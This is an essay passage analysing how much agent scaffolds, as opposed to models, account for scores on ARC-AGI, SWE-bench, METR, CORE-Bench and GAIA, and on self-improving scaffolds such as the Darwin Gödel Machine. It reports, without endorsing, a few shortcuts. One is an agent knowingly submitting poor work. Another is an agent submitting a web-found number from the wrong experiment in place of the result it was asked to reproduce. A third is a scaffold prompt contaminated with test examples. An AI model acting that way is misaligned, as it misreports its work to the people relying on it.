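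Contamination is harder to rule out. The public games had been online for months before Opus 5 came out, and anything it learned about them in training would help in NVIDIA's test but not in ARC Prize's. The fully private games, which ARC Prize reserves for its 2026 competition, would better test whether these scaffolds work on games that neither the models nor the scaffolds' designers have seen.

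NVIDIA built AVO to speed up programs that run on its graphics chips, and it worked continuously on one such job for seven days. It keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor steers it towards a new approach when it stops making progress. NVIDIA says it connected the same agent to the games and changed only the tools and the evaluation, although it took several ideas for the interface from VISTA, a harness for ARC-AGI-3. If this is accurate, much of AVO is general-purpose, like a memory, rather than specific to certain games, like a rule about matching colours.

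According to NVIDIA, another scaffold, VISTA, also completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. Since different scaffolds can bring the same model to the top score, no one scaffold's particular design can be essential. Opus 5 seems to need a way to keep and examine its history, but several different ways work.

### A search with no language model

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry from the benchmark's 2025 preview that explores each game systematically without a language model. The program divides the grid into blocks of a single colour and ranks them by how clickable they look. It also keeps a map of every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. If the current state has a promising untried action, the program takes it. Otherwise, it follows the shortest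 known route to a state that has one.

The program learns nothing from one level to the next, yet in full-length runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. In a shorter comparison on the three private preview games, with 4,000 moves per game, it solved 10 levels, compared with 6 for random moves and 5 for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write programs. So in 2025, a program built on a few human ideas about exploration did better on these games than a language model with a scaffold.

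This doesn't make the search program intelligent in Chollet's sense. Its designers supplied the method, and it works only in games where an action always has the same effect and the number of possible states is manageable. It also needs many actions. The preview ranked entries by levels solved and used action counts only to break ties, so a single game could take up to 96,000 actions. The present formula gives 1% of the credit for a level that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline.

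## How much scaffolds matter on other tasks

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because its games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. On other tasks, researchers who changed the scaffold but kept the same model have found anything from no detectable difference to a difference of about 50 percentage points.

### One model, four ways of solving a puzzle

ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, consists of static puzzles. Each one shows about three pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, in four arrangements on the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set. They did no training on ARC puzzles and switched off the model's built-in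 reasoning mode throughout.

In the simplest arrangement, the model returns the answer grid in a single call. In the second, it also gets one call but must write out its analysis first. In the third, a pipeline, five copies of the model look for patterns and summarize what they find, and five more read the summaries and each write a Python program for the rule. Software runs the programs on the example pairs, ranks them by how many they get right, merges those that predict the same answer, and submits the top two answers. The fourth arrangement, the orchestrator, also lets a copy whose program keeps failing request a new search for patterns and list the ideas that have already failed.

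| Arrangement | Answers allowed | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One call with written analysis | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

Every row uses the same weights, so the 52-point gain can't come from a better network. Little of it comes from the extra answer. The pipeline still solved 54.75% with one answer, and a program picked at random from the orchestrator's five would be right 56.2% of the time, 40 points above the single call.

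The difference in cost is a bigger problem. The orchestrator costs about 310 times as much as the single call. For the same $0.62, someone could make 155 calls with written analysis and submit the two most common answers. Moghe and Chin don't report that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from organizing the calls well and how much from making more of them. In the studies of debate among copies of a model, a plain vote usually did about as well as debate. Here, though, the scaffold can test each candidate rule against the examples, which a vote can't do.

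Leaving reasoning mode off may also increase the gain, because a model that reasons at length before answering already does some of what the pipeline does.

One puzzle shows what the orchestrator contributed. The solver has to draw a border around a shape, and two rules for its thickness fit all five examples. One rule depends on the size of the innermost region and the other on arithmetic with gaps and colour numbers. They give different answers only on the test grid, where the right thickness is 4 and the arithmetic rule gives 5. All five of the pipeline's programs used the arithmetic rule. So did four of the orchestrator's five, but the fifth copy of the orchestrator requested a new search and found the size rule. The software merged the four identical answers into one and submitted both candidates, so the puzzle counted as solved. The scaffold made it possible to find the right rule,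 but the system could not tell which rule was right, so it needed to submit both answers.

Moghe and Chin repeated the experiment on 99 of the puzzles with another open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. With a single call, Qwen solved 17% and DeepSeek 15%. With the orchestrator, Qwen solved 55% and DeepSeek 70%. The scaffold helped both models a great deal, but it also revealed a difference between them that was not visible with single calls.

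### Programming

The largest collection of comparisons for programming is the SWE-bench leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed its published results without running any models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, only 61 of the 134 entries named a single identifiable model. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Among scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points.

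SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, gave models commands designed for editing code. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it solved 33.6% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest score among nine scaffolds for that model. The highest was 63.4%. SWE-agent trailed another scaffold, epam-ai-run, by 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 10 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

These gaps don't cleanly measure a scaffold's effect, because each team chose its own model and put in a different amount of work. A scaffold's name doesn't always identify a single system either, since epam-ai-run entered three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, and few models had nine.

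Liu and colleagues come closest to dividing the scores between model and scaffold. They fitted a formula in which each score is an overall average plus a fixed amount for the scaffold and a fixed amount for the model. The scaffold amounts spanned 37.6 points and the model amounts 47.9. The formula's almost perfect fit is weak support for it, because it has 16 adjustable numbers (the average, nine for the scaffolds and six for the models) and only 20 scores to match.

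A separate test counts against the formula. If each scaffold added a fixed amount, the gap between two scaffolds would be the same for every model. In six of the nine cases Liu and colleagues could check, the gap varied between models by more than chance would explain. The order of two scaffolds, Agentless and epam-ai-run, even reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. So no standard correction can turn a system's score into a score for its model. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading the two ranges as shares of the variance.

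Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that changing the scaffold alters scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a separate analysis of the benchmark, it concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do. That fairly describes the leaderboard's history, when some teams had much better scaffolds than others. But a developer who already has a good scaffold may gain less from a new one than from a new model.

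METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested this more directly. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose possible next actions and several more rate the proposals. Users had objected that Claude Code and Codex would surely do better, since Anthropic and OpenAI have spent far more effort on them.

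Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code did so 50.7% of the time, which is almost exactly even. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of the resamples, which suggests, but not conclusively, that Triframe works better.

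Judging from the transcripts, the commercial products may have had no advantage because developers built them for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, saw that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. Time horizons are imprecise, so METR's result doesn't rule out a moderate difference between scaffolds. But a plain loop did about as well as one of the most elaborate coding products available, which would be surprising if much of the skill came from the product's scaffold.

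### The same scaffold at the top and the bottom

A scaffold can also make a capable model look weak. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce a result. They ran three models on 39 tasks, using three scaffolds for each model: its maker's own, an open-source coding agent called OpenCode, and CORE-Agent, which researchers designed for this benchmark.

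| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst scores in the table. Small gaps mean little, because reasoning settings differed in several cells, including those for Opus 4.6, and one task is worth 2.6 points. But GPT-5.4 had the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores in the two differ by 17 tasks.

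Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out what went wrong. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a graph in 1% of cases with Codex and 56% with CORE-Agent. This worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code. Most of CORE-Agent's deficit came from such cases.

In one task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that the links to its data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. It searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, also found the broken links, but it replaced them and solved the task. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the code, diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and finished.

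GPT-5.4 could diagnose and repair faulty code, but CORE-Agent led it to do something else, so it would be odd to say that Codex supplied 44 points' worth of intelligence. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, CORE-Agent was a bad background condition for this model, like a badly lit room for Kevin. A low score in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, while a high score is better evidence that it has one, provided the scaffold isn't doing the task itself.

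Earlier results had made CORE-Agent look like a good choice. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs. They also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialized ones on three of the benchmarks. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench. They concluded that general scaffolds sacrifice a good deal of accuracy. But Codex and OpenCode, which are also general, later did much better than CORE-Agent with GPT-5.4, so the weakness may have been in the particular scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues built.

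The leaderboard's data can't settle the question. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that each benchmark it took from the leaderboard includes only two scaffolds, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that many of the "specialist" scaffolds are quite general.

Models from different makers also did best in different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a test of how well AI systems use websites. Claude models were more accurate with BrowserUse, which automates a browser, while OpenAI's models were more accurate with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points.

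### One agent or a team

Starace (2026) published the plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a comparison of scaffolds, before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out. In the third, one copy of the model planned, another acted and another rated the progress.

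On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the team. This 28-point gap is the study's headline result, but a fault in the handling of Anthropic's web tool ended many runs early, mostly in the two scaffolds with planners. Starace left those runs out, but counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Neither figure is ideal, and leaving the runs out would inflate the planners' scores if the fault occurred mainly on harder questions.

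The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct and the team therefore differed in both their tools and how they organized the work. Across both levels, Opus gained about as much from planning alone as from the team, which suggests that the shared tools, or the planning, mattered more than the team.

The two scaffolds with planners had the same tools, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether a team helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned and then acted, and 75.2% with the team. GPT-5.5's scores varied little across all three scaffolds, by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Anthropic models, did badly when it had to follow its own plan, presumably because it isn't good at planning. It scored 22.6% on the easier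 questions that way, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Anthropic models on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, so a scaffold that made them plan may have replaced a feature that users would normally leave on.

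Codex gives a simpler test of teams because it can start subagents. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, where it scored 94.9% without subagents and 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% with up to one, three, six and nine at a time. On 19 tasks from mostly different fields, it scored 89.5% without subagents and 84.2% with up to nine, a difference of one task. Extra agents brought no clear benefit, though the scores without them left little room for improvement on either set.

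Running several copies of a model helps most when the copies can search independently and their findings can be checked. In the ARC-AGI-1 pipeline, using five pattern searchers instead of one raised the best score from 45.5% to 57.5%. Reproducing a paper's result is mostly sequential because each repair depends on the last error, so there is less work to divide among copies.

### What else can change along with the scaffold

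A fair comparison changes only the scaffold, and hardly any of these studies did that. The most common other difference is the budget. A scaffold that makes more calls may score higher because it uses more computation, and one that uses many tokens may score lower because it runs out of them. METR checked whether running out of tokens mattered by giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

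A model may also score well in its maker's scaffold partly because it trained there. METR used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version specialized for coding, and concedes that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. However, an earlier METR test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex found no major improvement. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 did best in OpenAI's scaffold, but Opus 4.6 did best in a scaffold other than Anthropic's.

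Designers sometimes adjust a scaffold on the same problems they use to test it. Moghe and Chin chose their pipeline's settings by comparing results on the 400 test puzzles. They say similar settings scored within a few points, so choosing settings this way probably explains little of the 52-point gain. Kapoor and colleagues found a much worse case in an official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service test. They threw out the results because the scaffold's prompt contained worked examples from the test.

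Some differences in scores come from neither the model nor the scaffold. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limit, a brief rise in memory use can shut down a task that would otherwise have succeeded. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, but nobody can tell from that alone which change was responsible.

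High scores also hide differences between scaffolds. In the plain loop, Gemini and GPT-5.5 correctly answered every Level 2 GAIA question that came with documents, so planning could not have raised their scores. If one scaffold scores 95% and another 100%, the gap is only 5 points even though the better scaffold has eliminated every error. Starting from a very low score makes differences look larger. The 52 points on ARC-AGI-1 are measured from a single call with no reasoning, which few people would now use for such a puzzle.

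### Where the scaffold's share is large

The scaffold makes the most difference compared with a single model call, or with a loop that lacks something the task requires. It also helps a lot when ordinary software can check an answer exactly and with little compute. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle comes with examples that a candidate program must reproduce, so the scaffold can test many mediocre guesses and select a good one. The scaffold's effect on long research tasks is intermediate. On GAIA's harder questions, the choice of scaffold mattered for most of the models, but the best scaffold depended on the model.

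The share is small when every scaffold in the comparison already lets the model act, see what happened and try again. METR's tasks are the clearest example. It can also be small when the task needs no tools. Starace cites a study by Gringras that ran 62,808 safety-benchmark tests on six leading models in four set-ups. The study found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same.

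This pattern supports attributing intelligence to the model on most programming work, because a loop of a few dozen lines is easy to write and works with any capable model. The case for the whole system is stronger on problems like the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where DeepSeek alone often wrote the wrong rule and only the software that ran its programs could reject it.

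## Whether scaffolds are absorbed into models or written by them

The line between model and scaffold moves over a few years, though these comparisons treat it as fixed. Developers train new models to do things that scaffolds did for old ones, a process we can call absorption. Models have also begun to write scaffolds, including their own. Someone who attributes intelligence to the model can appeal to both developments. If the next model won't need the scaffold, or if the model wrote it, little of the credit seems due to the scaffold.

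### How step-by-step reasoning got inside

The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best and most general scaffold ideas to end up behind the interfaces through which companies sell their models. Its example in *ARC-AGI-3* is chain-of-thought, or reasoning step by step in writing.

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of 12, and someone buys seven packs and gives away 15 pens. A model that must answer immediately has to do both calculations at once. In 2022, researchers found that models reasoned better, with no change to their weights, when the prompt got them to write out the steps. In this example, 84 would already be in the text when the model had to subtract 15. The foundation describes this early work as a third-party harness that DeepMind wrapped around GPT-3.

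Other scaffolds, such as Google's 32-answer vote with Gemini, called the model several times and combined the results. Zaharia and colleagues mention a chain of calls, developed by Microsoft, that beat GPT-4's own accuracy on medical exams by 9%.

According to the foundation, OpenAI then turned step-by-step reasoning into an internal harness, first called Q* and then Strawberry, and released it as the model o1. Such models are trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more likely. After enough training, the model writes out steps such as "7 × 12 = 84" without a prompt telling it to. It may also try another approach when the first one fails, which previously required a scaffold that drew several samples.

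The skill of choosing useful steps is now in a reasoning model's weights, but the model still has to write the steps out as tokens and read them back. The technique has moved from the scaffold into the model, but it still takes more than a single forward pass of the network. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in spring 2026 that the latest base models, which answer without this kind of reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

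### Tool calls and compaction

Models have absorbed only part of tool calling. Training can teach a model when to call a tool and how to write the request, but the scaffold still has to run the tool.

Models seem to have become better at writing the requests. At the AI Engineer Europe 2026 conference, Andrew Wilson of Anthropic recalled that early versions of Claude Code struggled with typed commands and with marking special characters so that the computer wouldn't misread them. Later versions could work for much longer. Both the model and the scaffold changed between those versions, so training doesn't explain all of the improvement. Training may also be unable to replace some parts of the scaffold, as OpenAI found when only a rule in code could guarantee a fixed format.

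Compaction is a weaker case of absorption because OpenAI moved it behind the interface, onto its own server, but not necessarily into the weights. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that a model may also be using its own tools there, where testers can't see them. So when a feature disappears from public scaffolds, an outsider often can't tell whether a company has trained it into the network or just moved the code.

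### CSET's four cases

Jonah Schiestle and Andrew Imbrie call the route from scaffold to model "system-to-model innovation" in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They explain it with a self-driving car that has cameras, radar and laser sensors. Its makers could train a separate network for each sensor and combine the predictions, or train one network on all the signals. Either design can replace the other, so a team that adds a new sensor network to the first design may inspire a better single network.

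People who argue that models absorb their scaffolds cite four cases from the last decade or so. The original AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and AlphaGo Zero combined these in a single network. Chain-of-thought prompting led to o1. In retrieval, OneGen finds the documents and writes the answer in a single pass, and Cohere developed its Command R models to work with retrieved text. The last case is circuit breakers, a form of safety training that interrupts harmful replies from inside the model, where developers might otherwise rely on an external filter.

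In some of these cases the model took over only part of the scaffold's job. AlphaGo Zero still used a search program outside its network to look ahead through possible moves, and Command R still needs something else to supply the documents.

CSET concludes that progress comes from people who build systems around other companies' models as well as from the large companies that make the models, because later models absorb some of the builders' ideas. It therefore recommends that governments subsidize safety testing for small firms, give researchers computing power to run existing models as well as to train new ones, and watch which countries are putting models into systems, as an early sign of what future models may do. The four successes that the researchers picked out show that models can absorb ideas from scaffolds, but not what proportion of those ideas they absorb. Many scaffolds presumably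 go out of use.

### What one developer took out

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of such removals in March 2026. His scaffold built complete applications from requests about a sentence long. His working principle was that every part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

One part he removed was the context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared what it estimated to be the limit of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, so an earlier scaffold cleared the window and started a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets.

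The scaffold he built for Opus 4.5 had a planner, a generator and an evaluator, all of them Claude. The planner expanded the request into a specification. The generator wrote the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and sent the generator back if a sprint fell short. When he asked for a program for making retro video games, Opus 4.5 working alone produced one in which the game ignored the player's controls. With the full scaffold, he could play the game, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

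He then tried cutting the scaffold back drastically, but couldn't match the earlier results. After that he removed one part at a time, and Opus 4.6 came out during this work. With the new model the sprints were unnecessary, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program without them. He kept the planner, because without it the generator began coding too soon and built fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end of a build instead of after every sprint. It still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

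Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and that this boundary moves outward with each new model. He also added instructions to the new version on building AI features into applications, a subject recent enough that Claude's training data covered it thinly. He thinks the range of useful scaffolds moves as models improve but doesn't shrink.

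This is one developer's judgement of a few long runs, and the requests differed before and after the change. But removing parts one at a time gives better evidence than most such accounts offer, and the result fits Boris Cherny's report that his team deletes parts of Claude Code with each new model.

A part of a scaffold can also become unnecessary without the model absorbing it. Opus 4.5 stopped needing context resets because it lost the habit that had made them useful, not because it learned to reset its own context. The sprints are closer to absorption, since Opus 4.6 presumably divides up some of the work itself.

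### What absorption shows about the earlier network

Even if training could put an ability into the weights, it doesn't follow that the network had the ability all along and the scaffold only drew it out. Training o1 changed the weights, so o1's success is no evidence of what the old weights could do. Similarly, someone who learns to do long division in her head didn't have that ability when she still needed paper.

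The prompting experiments give some evidence that GPT-3 could already reason a little. The model did better, with no change to its weights, when the prompt showed it how to set out its work but contained none of the answers. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model succeeded under a favourable condition. If a model fails under every prompt and succeeds only after months of further training, its success is not evidence that it could reason before the training.

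### A scaffold that rewrites itself

A scaffold is mostly text and code, and language models can write both. Most systems in which a model improves its scaffold use the same loop. The model looks at records of past attempts and proposes a change to the instructions, tools or memory. The system tests the changed scaffold on some tasks, then keeps or discards the change.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

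It begins with a single agent, made up of a model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool can only show or replace a whole file. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. One feature added this way was a better editing tool, which shows selected lines and replaces specific pieces of text. The new agent then attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.

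The machine archives every agent that still works, even if it scores badly, and any archived agent may become the parent of the next. An agent is more likely to be chosen if it has a high score and few children. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent, yet its descendants went on to beat all their predecessors.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of smaller programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so choosing it on a small set of tasks made it look better than it was. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be slightly high for the same reason.

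Zhang and colleagues also ran two weaker versions, and the full machine outperformed both. In one, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the modifications. This version progressed early on but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, so each change had to build on the latest working agent, and one bad change made the next improvement harder.

They then put other models into the best SWE-bench scaffold without any further search.

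| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The newer Claude model was no better than the older one in the starting scaffold, but 9.5 points better in the evolved one. If we divide the credit as for the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the scaffold accounts for about 35 points of the 39.5-point gain from 20.0% to 59.5%, and the model for about 4. The scaffold's share is so large partly because the starting scaffold was poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 63.4% in other teams' scaffolds, so much of the automated improvement matched what people had already built.

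In the table, the newer Claude model gained more from scaffolding than the older one. Other evidence on whether better models gain less is mixed. The gap between two SWE-bench scaffolds narrowed with a newer Claude model, but in Starace's results better models sometimes gained less and sometimes more. This is likely because scaffolds help in different ways. A part that makes up for a weakness, like the context reset, stops helping once the model no longer has that weakness, while one that gives the model more to work with, like a single-line editor, may help more when the model knows which lines to change.

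The scaffolds carried over to new tasks unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points over the starting agent, while the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 30. SWE-bench tasks often involve several files, so a scaffold that can handle them may already contain most of what Polyglot's smaller tasks require.

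### Rewriting a scaffold in the middle of a game

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its scaffold between attempts. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a scaffold that could improve during one long attempt. They had begun with Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which people repeatedly refined the scaffold around Google's Gemini until the two together became the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue. Gemini wrote much of that scaffold's code, but a commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* pointed out that it did so on a person's instructions and didn't design or test the scaffold.

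In Continual Harness, the model edits four things as it plays a game: its instructions, a memory of facts, small Python programs called skills, and subagents for particular jobs. From time to time, a separate call to a model, the Refiner, rereads the record of play and revises all four. In Pokémon, the system started with no memory or hand-made tools. It closed most of the gap to a scaffold that experts had built by hand, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which reviews earlier systems of this kind. With the smaller model Flash-Lite, though, progress stalled below 20%.

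Karten's blog post *Continual Harness*, which has the same title as the paper, reports a later test on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It compares the system with Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills and memories. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Continual Harness scored 20.54% for $774, and Hermes scored 8.25% for $5,674.

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 to 64. But it averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. Under the benchmark's formula, a level at 1.48 times the baseline earns 46% of the credit, and one at 15.3 times earns 0.4%. The averages exaggerate the contrast, because Continual Harness stopped a game once a level took more than five times the baseline, and Hermes had no such rule. The difference in score is more reliable, since a level that takes more than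 five times the baseline earns less than 4% of the credit.

Judging by the records, Continual Harness probably needed fewer actions because the model reused skills it had saved earlier, which produced 62% of the actions in those runs. With Hermes, the model made 18,717 tool calls, about 13 of which saved a skill or a memory. It kept rewriting much the same search programs and grid readers because it used each one once and then lost it. The two scaffolds gave the same model similar abilities, but it built a lasting collection of skills only with Continual Harness.

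People still contributed to this result by making three changes for ARC-AGI-3. The Refiner now also runs when the player finishes a level or loses. Each memory carries a rating of how well confirmed it is. The scaffold also no longer rebuilds the prompt after steps that don't affect the game, which keeps the model's reasoning intact while it edits its skills.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious system. The model can change only declared parts of the scaffold, and each change must pass a test before the system accepts it. In one task, the original scaffold ended the run without producing the required answer file, while the edited one produced the file and checked it. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with the model and evaluator held fixed. The system also maintained performance on tasks set aside from the search. But it seems to use those tasks to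 decide which changes to accept, which makes them a weaker test of transfer than Polyglot was for the agent evolved on SWE-bench.

### The tools Astra made for its games

GPT-6 Astra has built such tools without a system for evolving scaffolds. ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 in PRO-LONG, the Duke team's scaffold. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, simulate the rules, search for a solution and plan moves. On longer runs, these programs grew into small libraries.

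The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with maze_solver.py, which only found routes. It then wrote combat_solver.py for fighting and patrol_solver.py to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

Astra also made up a shorthand for each game in its notes. A note might read "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction they face. Other notes listed several moves of a mechanism in order. The shorthand served some of the functions of a program, although it was only text. ARC Prize had seen other models invent shorthand, but found Astra's notes more precise and denser.

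### Whose cleverness a self-written scaffold contains

The strongest objection to scaffolds was that they contain their programmers' intelligence, as the hand-written colour rule did in the invented game. Suppose the model works out that rule during play and saves it as a program. The system starts with no more knowledge than before, so the priors stay at 0.40. If the success rate rises to 100% and the other terms don't change, the measured intelligence rises from 0.17 to 0.43, whereas the programmer's rule lowered it. The finished scaffold might be identical to the programmer's, line for line, but Chollet's definition was meant to capture the difference in who worked out the rule. Astra's patrol_solver.py is as specific to one game as the colour rule, but nobody at Duke or ARC Prize wrote it.

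People did supply the place to run code and the signal that a level was complete. This is a weak objection in Astra's case, because human players receive the same signal. The objection is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its designers chose the benchmarks, whose tasks come with tests written by people. They also fixed the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, which the agents couldn't alter. Later improvements to the search have often come from people too. One example is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors. Its designers had the idea of favouring agents whose descendants do well over agents that only score well themselves.

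Some systems let the model control more of the search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) presents a system that revises its criteria for diagnosing an agent's faults as the agent improves. Even there, the researchers ran all the experiments on fixed benchmark tasks, so people still decided what counted as success.

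It is also unclear how much the machine discovered. Its best ideas included finer editing tools, several attempts at each problem, and a second model to pick the best attempt. People had already built scaffolds with all of these, and the model's training data may well have described them. The machine deserves credit for finding out which of them worked, in what form and in what order, but less than it would for inventing them.

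If the programmer doesn't get the credit, it may seem that the network must, since it wrote the scaffold. Much of the evidence supports this. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports on Live-SWE-agent, which starts from the minimal mini-SWE-agent and writes new tools while it works on a problem. With Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified. When the much weaker GPT-5-Nano tried to improve itself in the same way, its score fell by 68.2% of its original value. This kind of self-improvement seems to help only if the network is already capable.

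But both versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same weights, and the one whose modifier kept its original tools soon stopped making progress. The later improvements therefore came from the network together with the tools it had already made. A study by Lin and colleagues, summarized in *Harness Self-Evolution*, found that a model's ability to write good scaffolds doesn't reliably correlate with its ability to use them, and that neither reliably correlates with how well it does tasks in the first place. One response, in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), is to leave the model that solves the tasks unchanged and train a second one to propose changes to its scaffold.

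Models can also absorb scaffolding that earlier models wrote. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a model saves useful computations as skills while its weights stay fixed, and the record of its work can then serve as training data for later models. If a company trained a model on Astra's games of tu93, the new model might predict the patrols without writing a program. The ability would then have passed from one network to another through a file, and no one could tell from testing the new model alone that the file had existed.

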